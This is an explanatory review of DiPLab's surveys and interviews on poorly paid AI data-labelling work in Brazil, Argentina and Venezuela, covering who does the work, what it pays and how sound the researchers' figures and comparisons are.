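# Antonio Casilli and DiPLab's research on AI micro-work in Brazil and Latin America

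## Who carried out this research, and how did they reach the workers?

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at Telecom Paris, and colleagues in France, Brazil and Argentina study people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling photographs or transcribing recordings, that help build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Between 2020 and 2023 they surveyed and interviewed these workers across Latin America. Most were young and, by local standards, well educated, and they earned little. Their reliance on this income depended heavily on the local economy. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) found that the work was the main source of income for three quarters of Venezuelan respondents, compared with about a third of Brazilian and Argentine respondents.

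### Micro-work and data work

In *Microwork in Brazil*, Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli (2023) define micro-work as simple, repetitive tasks done on demand on digital platforms for a few cents each. Since then, after a dispute over what that word implies, the group has mostly used "data work", which covers tasks that produce, label or check data for AI, as well as tasks done in place of AI, whoever organises them. Someone who labels images in a subcontractor's office on an employment contract does data work, but hardly micro-work in the 2023 sense.

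The newer term, "data work", has loose boundaries. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) include work paid by the hour or by the project as well as by the piece. They also count paid likes and comments on social media as data work "to different degrees", reasoning that these clicks train the algorithms that rank and recommend content. This matters for interpreting the surveys, because the respondents use a platform that offers much besides AI tasks.

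In 2020 Tubaro, Casilli and Marion Coville sorted what such workers do for AI into three functions: preparation, verification and impersonation. Preparation means making and labelling the data from which a system learns. For example, a worker marks the eyes, nose and mouth in photographs of faces for a company developing face recognition. Verification means checking the output of a system that is already running, as when a worker listens to a recording and checks whether a voice assistant transcribed it correctly. Impersonation means doing by hand what the system is supposed to do.

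The plainest case of impersonation involves "smart" cameras in French shops, which were meant to alert staff automatically to shoplifters. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, found that workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, were spotting the shoplifters. Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli (2024), in *Fabricar os dados* ("Making data"), explain that the workers were ostensibly labelling clips of suspicious behaviour, each in under a minute, but some clips were live feeds from clients' shops, so the workers were in effect remote security guards.

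Click farms pay people to like and follow a client's profile so that it looks popular. This work seems to fit the scheme in two places. Viana Braz (2021), in *Heteromação e microtrabalho no Brasil*, treats it as impersonation, because clients buy it as an automated service. In their article on supply chains, Tubaro and colleagues point out that the same clicks also feed into preparation.

### The researchers and their funders

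Casilli and Paola Tubaro, a research professor at the French National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS), co-founded DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor), a research programme at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris. They first studied France, in 2018–19, and then Madagascar, Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America. The programme has kept growing, and Casilli's *I Contributed to International Report on Democracy at Work* lists fieldwork in Venezuela, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and six African countries.

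Matheus Viana Braz, a psychologist, directed the Brazilian study with the two of them. At the time, he coordinated LATRAPS, the laboratory on work, health and subjectivity at Minas Gerais State University, according to Casilli's announcement of the results, *Who trains the data for Artificial Intelligence in Brazil?* LATRAPS researchers also carried out interviews.

Three more people co-wrote the comparison of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. Juana Torres Cierpe, a labour sociologist at the French computing institute Inria, specialises in Latin American platform work and also co-wrote the article on supply chains. Mariana Fernández Massi and Julieta Longo are researchers at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. Fernández Massi studies how automation changes working time, and Longo studies the working conditions of freelancers.

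Tubaro and colleagues declare public grants for the Latin American work from the CNRS, the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme Paris-Saclay (a social-science research centre) and FAPEMIG, the research foundation of the state of Minas Gerais. They report no competing interests. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) also lists the French National Research Agency as a funder of DiPLab's wider programme. A grant linked to the trade union Force Ouvrière helped fund the first French study.

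### Fifty-four platforms

Researchers had to know which platforms Brazilian workers used before they could survey them. By November 2020, Viana Braz had counted 54 micro-work platforms operating in Brazil and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | What workers do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data production and AI training | Label images, transcribe audio, classify advertisements, moderate content | Appen, Clickworker, Amazon Mechanical Turk, Microworkers |
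| Market research | Answer commercial or academic questionnaires | Toluna, SurveyTime, QualiBest |
| Social media boosting (click farms) | Follow, like and comment, through fake profiles | Dizu, GanharNoInsta |
| Small freelance services | Write testimonials, translate short texts, record audio messages | Vintepila, Vinteconto |
| Remote usability testing | Try out websites, apps and games and report faults | uTest, UserFeel |

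Viana Braz concedes that the categories overlap. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a pioneering platform launched in 2005, carries academic surveys as well as AI tasks. By a later count, 29 of the 54 platforms offered work that generates, annotates or verifies data for machine learning. Twenty-two of the platforms were based in the United States and 13 in Brazil. The AI-training sites were mostly American and offered tasks in English, while the click farms were mostly Brazilian and operated in Portuguese.

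Viana Braz also used a commercial measurement service to look up web traffic for June 2021. Appen had about 542,000 individual visitors from Brazil, Clickworker had 299,000, and Microworkers, where the team later ran its survey, had 62,000. These figures are rough and probably too low, since several platforms send workers to a separate site to do the tasks, but they suggest that the survey drew on a fairly small part of the Brazilian market.

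### Two linked surveys

The Spanish-language study came first. In mid-December 2020 the researchers registered as a client on Microworkers and posted a questionnaire in Spanish. Microworkers is a US-based marketplace platform, a website that matches clients with individual workers task by task, with no lasting commitment. The questionnaire had over a hundred questions on schooling, family, jobs, income, internet use and platform habits, and took 29 minutes on average. Molina, Tubaro and colleagues (2023), in *Research Ethics in the Age of Digital Platforms*, report 1,134 complete responses from Latin America and 343 from Spain by early February 2021. Between March and September the team held video interviews of about 45 minutes with some of the respondents.

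All this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had pushed many people to look for work they could do at home. In spring 2022, to check whether their results were specific to that period, the researchers sent a follow-up questionnaire to the earlier Microworkers respondents and ran the original one on Clickworker, another international platform. The follow-up showed high turnover, though it was lower in Venezuela and especially in Argentina. Tubaro and colleagues take this to mean that restrictions on movement had drawn people to micro-work everywhere in 2021, while bad economic conditions kept them doing it in those two countries a year later. The researchers did more interviews with Argentine workers in autumn 2023.

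| | Spanish-language study | Brazilian study |
|---|---|---|
| Main questionnaire | Microworkers, from December 2020; Clickworker, spring 2022 | Microworkers, January 2023 |
| Responses | 1,675 (220 from Argentina, 214 from Venezuela) | 477 |
| Second-wave responses | 286 | None |
| Interviews | 62 (15 from Argentina, 22 from Venezuela) | 15 |

Other publications from the same fieldwork give different totals. Casilli and colleagues count 283 Venezuelan questionnaires and 19 interviews, while the article on supply chains has 2,428 questionnaires, including those from Spain. The totals probably differ because each publication includes different rounds and countries, but anyone quoting a sample size should name the publication it comes from.

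The Brazilian study worked in the opposite order, starting with observation and later using a questionnaire. After explaining the research to the administrator of each of 22 Facebook and WhatsApp groups, Viana Braz followed the groups' daily messages for seven months in 2020. The groups had about 16,000 registered profiles in total. The observation continued into 2021 and expanded to 24 groups. In 2022 the team invited individual members to in-depth interviews. Ten women and five men aged 22 to 54 took part, and 13 of the 15 had university degrees.

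In January 2023, the researchers posted a Portuguese version of the Spanish questionnaire on Microworkers, with small changes for Brazilian conditions, and obtained 477 complete responses. They call this the largest study of data work ever conducted in Brazil. The earlier Brazilian studies that Viana Braz found were smaller, covering 52 and 149 workers on Mechanical Turk, and 16 on Appen and Lionbridge (now Telus).

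In the Spanish-language study, the interviewees came from the survey respondents, so their interviews can help explain their survey answers. The Brazilian interviewees came instead from the online groups and worked for Appen, Telus, OneForma and similar platforms, where projects tend to be longer and more tightly managed. Their accounts add to the Brazilian survey but describe partly different jobs from those in the survey.

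### Why the survey was itself a paid task

Data workers are scattered, work from home and are not listed in any public register. Molina and colleagues conclude that posting a survey as a paid task is practically the only way to reach a large and varied sample. They chose Microworkers because its workforce is more international than Mechanical Turk's, and they required only that respondents consent to take part and accept the data-protection policy. Acting as a client also gave them first-hand experience of hiring people this way.

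They were still uneasy about it. A worker who abandons a survey halfway loses a chance to improve the success rate that gives access to better tasks, which weakens the usual right to withdraw without consequences. Molina and colleagues therefore want ethics committees to treat these workers as a vulnerable population, and researchers to use the platforms only when a study cannot be done without them, as is presumably the case for a study of the workers themselves.

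Payment raises a sampling problem as well as an ethical one. The researchers paid Latin American respondents $5.50 and those in Spain $7, aiming to pay slightly more than the minimum wage without distorting incentives. For 29 minutes, $5.50 is about $11 an hour, several times the average hourly micro-work earnings of $2.10 to $3.30 reported in the same article. Molina and colleagues observe that workers with better equipment and organisation often quickly take the well-paid tasks and crowd out weaker workers. Their own questionnaire may likewise have attracted the more practised users of the site. The interview sample leans in a similar direction, since Venezuelans and other full-time workers were especially keen to take part.

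People who worked only on other platforms could not see the survey task. However, 342 of the 477 Brazilian respondents had also worked elsewhere, so the survey captured some of that experience. Other researchers surveyed workers on one of those platforms, Toloka, for *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025). DiPLab's survey also missed employees of data-labelling firms, and at least one such organisation operates in Argentina.

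According to Viana Braz and colleagues, platforms such as Appen and Telus handle confidential work by testing applicants, having them sign a non-disclosure agreement and moving them to a separate part of the site with set hours or quotas. In their article on supply chains, Tubaro and colleagues find that clients with sensitive data or proprietary technology tend to avoid open marketplaces. Preparation is widespread on those marketplaces, while verification and impersonation more often go to firms or chains of intermediaries. A questionnaire on Microworkers will therefore tend to reach people who do preparation, and it would not have reached the workers who watched the French shop cameras.

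The researchers respond that nobody knows how many people work on these platforms or who they are, so "notions of statistical representativeness hardly apply". This is partly fair, because without a list of the population they could not draw a random sample or weight the answers afterwards. But the sample is still biased, even if nobody knows how. A figure such as "64% are women" describes only the Brazilians who took a paid survey on Microworkers in January 2023. It cannot be used to estimate how many Brazilians do data work, or what share of them are women.

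Comparisons between Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela are more reliable. Workers in all three countries answered the same questions, in the same survey software, as the same kind of paid task, with the rest of Spanish-speaking Latin America as a benchmark. The task probably attracted similar people in each country, so large differences between the three are hard to attribute to the method. Small differences are less reliable, because the Brazilians answered up to two years later, after the worst of the pandemic, and on only one platform. Comparisons with the International Labour Organization's 2018 survey, which *Microwork in Brazil* uses as its global reference point, are weaker still, because that survey used a different questionnaire and covered five platforms and 75 countries.

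## Who does micro-work in Brazil, and what do they earn?

The 477 Brazilians who answered the Microworkers survey in January 2023 were mostly women (63.9%) and mostly aged 18 to 35 (70.6%). Six in ten lived with a spouse or partner, and 53% had children at home. Respondents averaged 15.5 hours of paid platform work a week and made US$112.05 a month from it. Viana Braz and colleagues put their average hourly rate at $1.80.

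Most of them came to the site for money, though flexible hours and working from home also mattered. Two thirds needed to earn a minimum amount on platforms to pay their bills. Apart from micro-work, 38.8% were unemployed, inactive or in informal work, meaning paid work outside the protection of labour law and social insurance. Of those with a formal job, 40.5% worked part-time. Over half had also tried online selling, gambling or sports betting, so micro-work seems to be one of several ways they try to earn extra income online.

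About 44% had a university degree. In the report's online abstract, Viana Braz and colleagues give a much higher figure, writing that "three out of five" had completed undergraduate education. In their three-country comparison, Tubaro and colleagues report that 43% had a bachelor's degree or more, 13% a shorter post-school qualification and 44% a secondary education or less, which supports the lower figure. The abstract's figure may combine the first two groups, which total 56%.

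A third of respondents (33.5%) had no other paid work. Elsewhere the same researchers describe what looks like the same third as having no other source of income, or as having data work as their main source. These descriptions are not equivalent, because a woman whose husband has a salary may do no other paid work and still not live off the platform. "No other paid work" is the most cautious of the three and implies that Brazilian workers are somewhat less dependent on platforms than the other two do.

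### Why most of them are women

Women are usually a minority in this kind of work. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports an International Labour Organization (ILO) survey in which only one worker in three was a woman, and one in five in developing countries. On Microworkers, nearly 70% were men. DiPLab's Spanish-language survey on that site also found mostly men in Argentina and Venezuela, so the questionnaire probably doesn't explain the Brazilian result.

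The explanation Tubaro and colleagues offer is that Brazilian women have more unpaid work at home and less paid work outside it. Women in the sample spent almost 40% more time than men on housework and care. The two publications between them give these contrasts:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Parent or guardian of at least one child | Almost two thirds | Under half |
| Rely on a partner to support the household | 62% | 40% |
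| Data work is the main source of income | Almost 40% | 24% |
| Log in at least once a day to look for tasks | 67.9% | 55.8% |
| Most common working hours | 2 pm to 6 pm (54.8%) | 6 pm to 10 pm (43.6%) |

Men typically log in for a long stretch after their main job, while women work in short spells through the working day. Tubaro and colleagues also write that 55% of the men were salaried employees, compared with 41% of the women. These percentages can't cover the whole Brazilian sample, because their table puts salaried employees at 29% of it. They fit the table if they exclude people with no other paid work.

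Care duties can't fully explain the difference, since Argentine and Venezuelan women presumably have them too. Tubaro and colleagues add an economic argument. Brazil's economy was fairly stable, so better-off people had little reason to do badly paid online tasks, and the work was left to people who could use a computer but had too little paid work, many of them mothers. In Argentina, high inflation made even small sums in dollars attractive to men who already had jobs. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three countries, and other explanations, such as how people in each country hear about the site, would fit the same figures.

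The women also earned slightly more than the men. Viana Braz and colleagues don't say how much more, but they attribute the difference to women logging in more often and working at hours when tasks pay better. Logging in more often would raise women's monthly earnings even at the same hourly rate as men. The explanation about working hours is plausible because 2 pm to 6 pm in Brasília in January is noon to 4 pm in New York, when American clients are at work, but the researchers publish no figures on pay by time of day.

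They call the women's advantage "a major novelty", but Berg and colleagues had already found women averaging a higher hourly rate than men on Microworkers in 2017. Berg and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the sexes on most platforms after accounting for factors such as education and experience.

### What the pay figures add up to

The main pay figures are slightly inconsistent. Monthly pay of $112.05 for 15.5 hours a week, or about 67 hours a month, works out to $1.67 an hour, not $1.80.

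The 13-cent gap need not be a mistake. Suppose one worker does 20 hours a month at $2.20 an hour and another does 40 hours at $1.40. The average of their rates is $1.80, but together they earn $100 for 60 hours, or $1.67 an hour. The first method counts each worker equally and the second counts each hour equally, so the first gives a higher answer whenever people who work fewer hours earn more per hour. Tubaro and colleagues confirm that both pay and hours were markedly skewed, with a few people far above the rest. This skew probably explains the gap, although missing answers could also produce it.

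The skew also means that the typical worker probably made less than either average. When asked how they used their platform earnings, 28% of the Brazilians said they had not earned enough to use.

Respondents said they had expected to earn an average of $320.98 on platforms in the previous month, nearly three times what they received. At $1.80 an hour, earning that much would take about 41 hours a week, equivalent to a full-time job.

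The hourly rate of $1.80 was above the legal minimum wage implied by the report's figures, which was about $254 a month, or roughly $1.47 an hour over a 40-hour week. However, for every paid hour, the average worker in the ILO survey spent 20 unpaid minutes on activities such as looking for tasks and taking tests. If Brazilians did the same, their effective rate was $1.35 an hour, which is below that minimum. They also had no paid leave or social insurance. Low monthly earnings therefore seem to come from too few paid hours as well as poor rates.

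The number of tasks is hard to reconcile with the average of 15.5 hours a week, or about 67 hours a month. According to Tubaro and colleagues, 81% of the Brazilians did fewer than ten data tasks a month, 8% did between ten and 20, and 11% did more. Ten tasks in 67 hours would mean nearly seven hours per task, on a site where tasks take minutes and pay cents. Skewed data can't explain the mismatch, because even if the 81% had worked no hours, the remaining 19% would have needed to average about 82 hours a week to bring the overall average up to 15.5.

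Respondents may have counted only AI-related tasks in one answer and all platform work in the other. They may instead have counted a batch of a hundred images as one task, or included time spent waiting and searching for tasks in their "paid" hours. If they included that time, they worked fewer paid hours and earned more than $1.80 for each. The publications don't resolve the question, so the 15.5 hours and anything calculated from them remain uncertain.

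It is also unclear whose total income was measured. The 2023 report gives $358.84 as workers' average monthly income from all sources, while the 2025 article calls the same amount, rounded to $359, household income. If it is the worker's own income, platforms supplied nearly a third of it. If it is household income, these households were very poor, since most respondents lived with a partner and many had children. Both publications compare the amount with an average of $524 for the general population, which is fair only if both figures measure the same kind of income. They also compare it with living costs of $1,038 a month for a single person in cities such as São Paulo. The article places slightly over half of respondents in such cities, but the report's 51% covers the whole states of São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais, including their smaller and presumably cheaper towns.

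### Is Brazilian pay so far below the world average?

Viana Braz and colleagues contrast Brazil's $1.80 with $4.43 from the ILO survey. Their report first describes $4.43 as the average for micro-workers generally, and later as the average for developing countries. The first description is right, because Berg and colleagues calculated the figure across all five platforms and all countries in 2017, counting only paid time. American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk raised that average considerably.

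| Hourly pay in US$ | Mean, paid time | Median, paid time | Mean, with unpaid time | Median, with unpaid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, all five platforms | 4.43 | 3.00 | 3.31 | 2.16 |
| ILO, Americans on Mechanical Turk | 8.51 | 7.50 | 6.54 | 5.63 |
| ILO, Microworkers only | 3.00 | 1.60 | 2.15 | 1.01 |
| DiPLab, Brazilians on Microworkers | 1.80 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

If the Brazilian rate also covers only paid time, the closest match is the $3.00 an hour for Microworkers. Brazilians earned 40% less than that, whereas the published comparison implies 59% less. The Microworkers figure is still an imperfect match, because it includes people in rich countries and is more than five years older than the Brazilian one. Berg and colleagues found regional averages between $1.33 and $2.22 an hour outside North America, Europe and Central Asia, with unpaid time included. Brazilian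 pay was therefore low, but probably not unusual for a country at its income level.

The report's health insurance comparison has a similar flaw. It compares the 31% of Brazilian respondents who had some insurance with 66% worldwide, but in the ILO survey, 66% is the share among people whose main income did not come from platform work. The overall figure was about six in ten. The gap is still wide, and 46% of the Brazilians had gone without some medical treatment in the past year because they couldn't afford it.

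In other ways the Brazilian workers were similar to the ILO's respondents. They did 15.5 paid hours a week, compared with 18.6 for the ILO's respondents, and 31.9% worked seven days a week, compared with 36%. The platforms were the main source of income for about a third of the Brazilians and 32% of the ILO's respondents.

### Strange tasks, rejected tasks and night work

The most detailed accounts of the work come from the interviews, which were mostly with people on platforms other than Microworkers. Helena, 54, photographed dog and cat excrement around the home to help train robot vacuum cleaners to avoid it. Another worker, Antonia, spent two days moving her dog's excrement around and took more than 250 pictures. The pay was a few cents a photo. At five cents each, 250 photos would have earned her $12.50. Angelica, 27, considered jobs like these "a necessary evil" because they often paid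 more than the normal ones.

Moderating violent and pornographic material was worse. Pedro, 23, checked Facebook advertisements for abuse, blood and weapons, and had an hour to finish each assignment. He knew a woman who had needed treatment afterwards, and he and another moderator wanted the platforms to provide psychological support. Even transcription could be tiring. Renata, 32, had to write down every cough and sneeze in recordings of people screaming and talking over one another, and eventually gave up on one recording.

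Many complaints were about how platforms treat workers. Claudia, 38, lost her place on a project without warning during the pandemic, got no answer to her emails and ended up seeing a psychiatrist. In the survey, 67.6% of workers who had gone unpaid for rejected tasks said they received no explanation. Rejection is a common grievance elsewhere too. Almost nine in ten of the ILO's respondents had had work rejected or payment refused, and only 12% thought every rejection was justified.

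Workers also complained that new tasks appear at times that suit clients in richer countries. Claudia described periods when she could only get tasks by waking at 3 or 4 am. Viana Braz and colleagues suggest that this may explain why 27.9% of respondents worked between 10 pm and 1 am, and 9.4% between 1 am and 5 am. The explanation fits the smaller group much better, since someone online at 11 pm may simply have finished another job or put the children to bed. Tubaro and colleagues later wrote that over a quarter of respondents start "in the early morning hours", but this seems to misdescribe the 10 pm to 1 am group. European office hours might require someone in Brasília to wake at 3 am, but American ones would not. Brazilians also do not seem especially badly off, since 43% of the ILO's respondents worldwide worked at night.

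Few of the workers had colleagues they could discuss problems with. Only 22% took part in WhatsApp, Telegram or Facebook groups for online workers, which some platforms forbid. The interviewees came from such groups, so they were better connected than most.

### Other evidence on Brazilian workers

A second Brazilian survey mainly reached people on the platforms that DiPLab's questionnaire missed. Bridi and Zanoni, sociologists at the Federal University of Paraná who are not part of DiPLab, analyse the answers of 99 micro-workers in *Plataformas digitales de microtrabajo en Brasil* (2024). Their team found respondents through social media groups and LinkedIn, and over half named Appen or Telus as their most important platform. The article came out after DiPLab's report, but the answers are older because the survey belongs to a project that published its results in 2022.

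Some findings agree with DiPLab's. Women were again a majority, at 56%. Pay was low, with 74% making less than two minimum wages a month from platforms. Platform work was the only source of income for 34%. Most worked no more than four hours a day and wanted to work more.

The surveys differ on workers' family lives. Of Bridi and Zanoni's respondents, 71% were single and 78% had no children. Even if every parent among them was a woman, only about 40% of the women could have been mothers, compared with almost two thirds in DiPLab's survey. The samples are small and were recruited differently, but clearly some women without children to look after do this work. Bridi and Zanoni also cite a 2019 study that found Brazilians on Mechanical Turk were mostly young, single men. The typical Brazilian micro-worker may well differ from one platform to the next.

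In the same survey, 56% of respondents said the platform assigned their tasks, and only 34% chose from a list. About half were very afraid of being arbitrarily excluded. Yet 60% did not want a formal job. They wanted a minimum monthly income, health insurance and pay for waiting time, while keeping their flexible hours.

Journalists have since reported on individual Appen workers. The Intercept Brasil's *The Platform Proletariat* describes Marcia, who joined a project rating advertisements on Meta's networks around the start of 2024, at a promised $3.50 an hour. On an average day she worked about three hours and was paid for a little over one, so her real rate was perhaps $1.30 an hour. Lílian, who had left a formal job after she began looking after her young daughter, made about $250 in a good month. She once worked two hours and found that the system had recorded six minutes. She temporarily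 lost access to the platform after a poor rating, while it still owed her $138.

These cases show how a decent advertised rate can shrink. Two of the women The Intercept Brasil interviewed chose the work because of their children, much as Tubaro and colleagues would expect. But reporters tend to pick striking cases, and Viana Braz collaborated on the investigation, so it is not fully independent of DiPLab's research.

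Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, argues that women who label data in Latin America carry three burdens at once: unpaid care, economic insecurity and unpredictable platform work. This is consistent with the Brazilian findings but can't confirm them, since the study's 30 participants were recruited in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, a company that uses data annotators. The paper reports that 68.8% of participants were women, which is impossible in a group of 30. The figure matches 11 out of 16, so perhaps only about half of the participants answered the question about gender.

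Nobody has a firm count of Brazilian micro-workers. According to official figures in Agência Brasil's *Brasil tem 2 milhões de pessoas que trabalham por aplicativos* (September 2026), about 2 million people did app-based work of all kinds in 2025, earning 12% less per hour than other workers. Bridi and Zanoni cite an estimate of almost 30,000 micro-workers in August 2021, based on traffic to the sites where the tasks are done. That is a small fraction of the Brazilian visitors in Viana Braz's traffic figures for Appen alone, from two months earlier. Most visitors never become regular workers, so the estimates depend heavily on how researchers convert visits into people.

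## Why do Venezuelans depend on the platforms more than Brazilians or Argentines?

Venezuelans earned the fewest dollars of the three groups in DiPLab's comparison, yet they were by far the most likely to live mainly off the platforms. Tubaro and colleagues report these figures:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
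| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 data tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Spend the earnings on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Save the earnings | 55% | 34% | 24% |
| Have not earned enough to use | 15% | 28% | 5% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | US$83 | US$112 | US$70 |

The averages probably make this look stranger than it is. About a third of the Argentines earned close to nothing and a few earned a lot, so the typical Argentine made less than the $83 average. Hardly any Venezuelans earned that little. The typical Venezuelan may have made as much as the typical Argentine or Brazilian, but the researchers don't publish medians.

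The difference is mostly due to what people could earn elsewhere. The next table compares platform earnings with local pay. The Venezuelan minimum wage comes from an article by Juana Torres Cierpe in Global Labour Column (2024), and the other figures come from DiPLab's publications on the three countries.

| | Local monthly pay | Average platform earnings as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, average for registered employees | $614 | 14% |
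| Argentina, legal minimum wage | $174 | 48% |
| Brazil, average income | $524 | 21% |
| Brazil, legal minimum wage | $254 | 44% |
| Venezuela, average wage | $138 | 51% |
| Venezuela, legal minimum wage | Under $4 | Over 17 times |

These ratios are rough because the Spanish-language surveys ran between late 2020 and 2022, while the wage figures are from 2022 and 2023, and an average wage for registered employees leaves out the worst-paid workers. The Argentine wages also appear to be converted at the parallel exchange rate. At the official rate, they would be about twice as high in dollars, and the 14% would fall to about 7%. Still, these problems are too small to explain the gap between 14% and 51%.

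Even in Venezuela, $70 is only half the average wage, so someone who left an average job for average platform earnings would lose money. But many jobs paid far less than average, and in bolivars, which were losing value quickly. People who worked full-time on the platforms presumably also made more than $70.

By 2023, average platform earnings covered only about a seventh of the cost of basic food for a family, which was $493.53, according to Global Labour Column. Many Venezuelans whose "main source of income" was platform work must therefore have had a very small total income.

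### Inflation, dollars and jobs

Under Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, Venezuela used oil money to widen access to education and computers. Oil prices then fell, and political instability and sanctions deepened the economic crisis that followed. Inflation was 600% in 2021 and 305.7% in 2022. Many educated Venezuelans who could use a computer could no longer buy enough food with their wages, and foreign platforms offered to pay them in dollars. Fewer than one in five of the Venezuelan respondents also had a salaried job.

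Torres Cierpe adds that Uber and the delivery app Rappi do not operate in Venezuela, so Venezuelans lack an option that people in neighbouring countries have. Venezuelans were also more likely to hear about online work from someone they knew (41% in DiPLab's survey, compared with 18% across Latin America).

Some workers earned very well for a time. One told Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) that he could make the usual monthly salary of $30 in a day online. He reported earning 50 cents to $1 a task, so he would have needed to complete 30 to 60 tasks to make that much. The survey average of $70 a month suggests that few workers had many such days.

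Argentines were drawn to the platforms mainly by the chance to earn dollars. The government restricted purchases of foreign currency at the official rate, so people traded dollars on parallel markets. In 2022 the parallel rate that people often used for online wallets was on average 98% above the official one, so a dollar earned online bought about twice as many pesos there. Real wages fell by 19.3% between December 2020 and 2023, but unemployment was low, at 6.3% in late 2022, so many Argentines kept their jobs and did data tasks on the side. More than half saved what they made, which Tubaro and colleagues connect with a fashion for small online investments. Workers also did not declare their platform income to the local tax authorities.

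Few Argentines could profitably do more data work. They needed online wallets, cryptocurrency or informal money changers to avoid the official exchange rate, and the supply of tasks was unpredictable. Even within Argentina, people without a steady wage were more likely to depend on the platforms. Half of the unemployed and 28% of the self-employed relied mainly on data work, compared with only 7% of those with salaried jobs.

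In Brazil, where the economy was steadier, the work drew mainly people who didn't have enough paid work elsewhere. Informal work accounted for 39% of the country's active workforce, and 21% of the Brazilian respondents were unemployed, compared with 13% in Argentina and 14% in Venezuela. Many Brazilians needed the money, but most had some other income or a partner who did.

The researchers think childcare draws Brazilian women into data work but pushes Venezuelan women out, because it leaves them less time to compete for tasks. Both can be true if competition is much fiercer in Venezuela, as the interviews suggest. But this explanation is hard to test, because it could account for childcare either drawing women in or pushing them out.

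The economic explanation has better support because it also fits what people did with the money. Venezuelans mostly bought necessities, while Argentines mostly saved. It also implies that Argentines should lose interest in the platforms if the gap between the exchange rates closes. The Argentine fieldwork ended in 2023, so these studies can't show whether that happens.

### Why the tasks pay Venezuelans so little

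A bad local economy explains why people accept low pay, but not why clients can offer so little. In their article on supply chains, Tubaro and colleagues argue that Venezuelans are in an especially weak position in AI production. Computing services made up only 0.02% of Venezuela's exports in 2005–10, so the country had no tradition of firms selling such work abroad. Venezuelans mostly deal with foreign clients individually, through marketplace platforms, and compete with many other Venezuelans.

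Some of them solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from automated programs, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. If each took ten seconds, a worker would make 18 to 54 cents an hour. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) gives a similar figure, 50 cents an hour, as the low end of Venezuelan data workers' pay. Others sell selfies for face recognition at $3 to $5 a set, and worry about where the pictures will end up.

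Workers then lose part of their earnings to fees as they move the money through online wallets, cryptocurrency, individual brokers and the black market before they can spend it locally. Bot Populi's *Platforms and the risk of precarity* describes workers finding brokers through relatives, neighbours and other data workers because fraud is so common. Those who kept their savings in cryptocurrency also lost money when prices collapsed. Dollar earnings reported in surveys therefore overstate what Venezuelan workers could spend.

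Power cuts, slow internet and old computers shut workers out of the more demanding tasks. They also make mistakes more likely on the tasks that remain, and a client who finds a mistake can refuse to pay.

One platform temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in any international project. It did this partly to diversify its workforce and partly because of allegedly "unsatisfactory" Venezuelan work. Under the cap, people who didn't submit quickly enough got nothing. Tubaro and colleagues found no such rule for any other Latin American country. Many interviewees also believed they were paid less than Colombians for the same task, but the researchers don't publish matched pay rates to confirm this.

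In Madagascar, by contrast, local firms hire the workers and provide the computers and internet connection. Workers have colleagues and steadier pay than on a marketplace, but contracts are often short, and Casilli and colleagues found that performance bonuses made up around half of their pay. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that an employment contract alone does not solve the problem, since the local firms have little money and face pressure from competitors.

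### Was Venezuelan work really worse?

Tubaro and colleagues attribute the complaints about quality to weak infrastructure rather than to the workers. This is plausible, since nearly two thirds of the Venezuelan respondents had degrees, often in engineering or computing, and could presumably manage tasks that less educated people elsewhere did well enough. A power cut halfway through a task can also make the work bad or late.

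But the evidence comes mainly from interviews with workers, who have good reason to blame their equipment. Workers also described using scripts, keyboard shortcuts and automatic translation to finish faster, which may be another cause. Some used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, to pass as residents of other countries. Rushing is reasonable when a task pays a fraction of a cent, and such shortcuts may save time without harming the results, but they may also produce careless answers.

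The researchers' explanation is plausible and probably part of the truth, but they haven't ruled out rushed work. They had no data to test it properly, which would mean comparing error rates on the same tasks across countries, and then among Venezuelans with good and bad connections. The cap doesn't prove that quality was poor either, because a client collecting voices or faces from many countries would want to limit the share from any one of them, however good the work was.

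### What happened when a platform paid by the hour

Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, tried a different way of paying Venezuelans. From March 2020 to April 2021, its Remotasks Plus programme offered them training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analysed the company's records of hours, quality, bonuses and payments for every participant, and interviewed former workers. This is unusually good evidence, because most research on platform pay relies on what workers remember.

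The offer was popular, and the workforce grew throughout 2020. Many people who had started the work as a sideline made it their main source of income. A small group came to do most of the work, while the majority put in little time.

The hourly wage did not make earnings secure. Posada and colleagues found that the criteria for bonuses, penalties and extra hours were unclear, and the company capped the hours it would pay for. Conditions worsened, participation fell in 2021, and then the programme closed. Venezuelans had quickly come to rely on a better offer that the company could easily withdraw. Remotasks called the programme an experiment, but it did not randomly assign workers to hourly pay, and the programme ran entirely during the pandemic, so it can't show how much of the growth was due to the wage.

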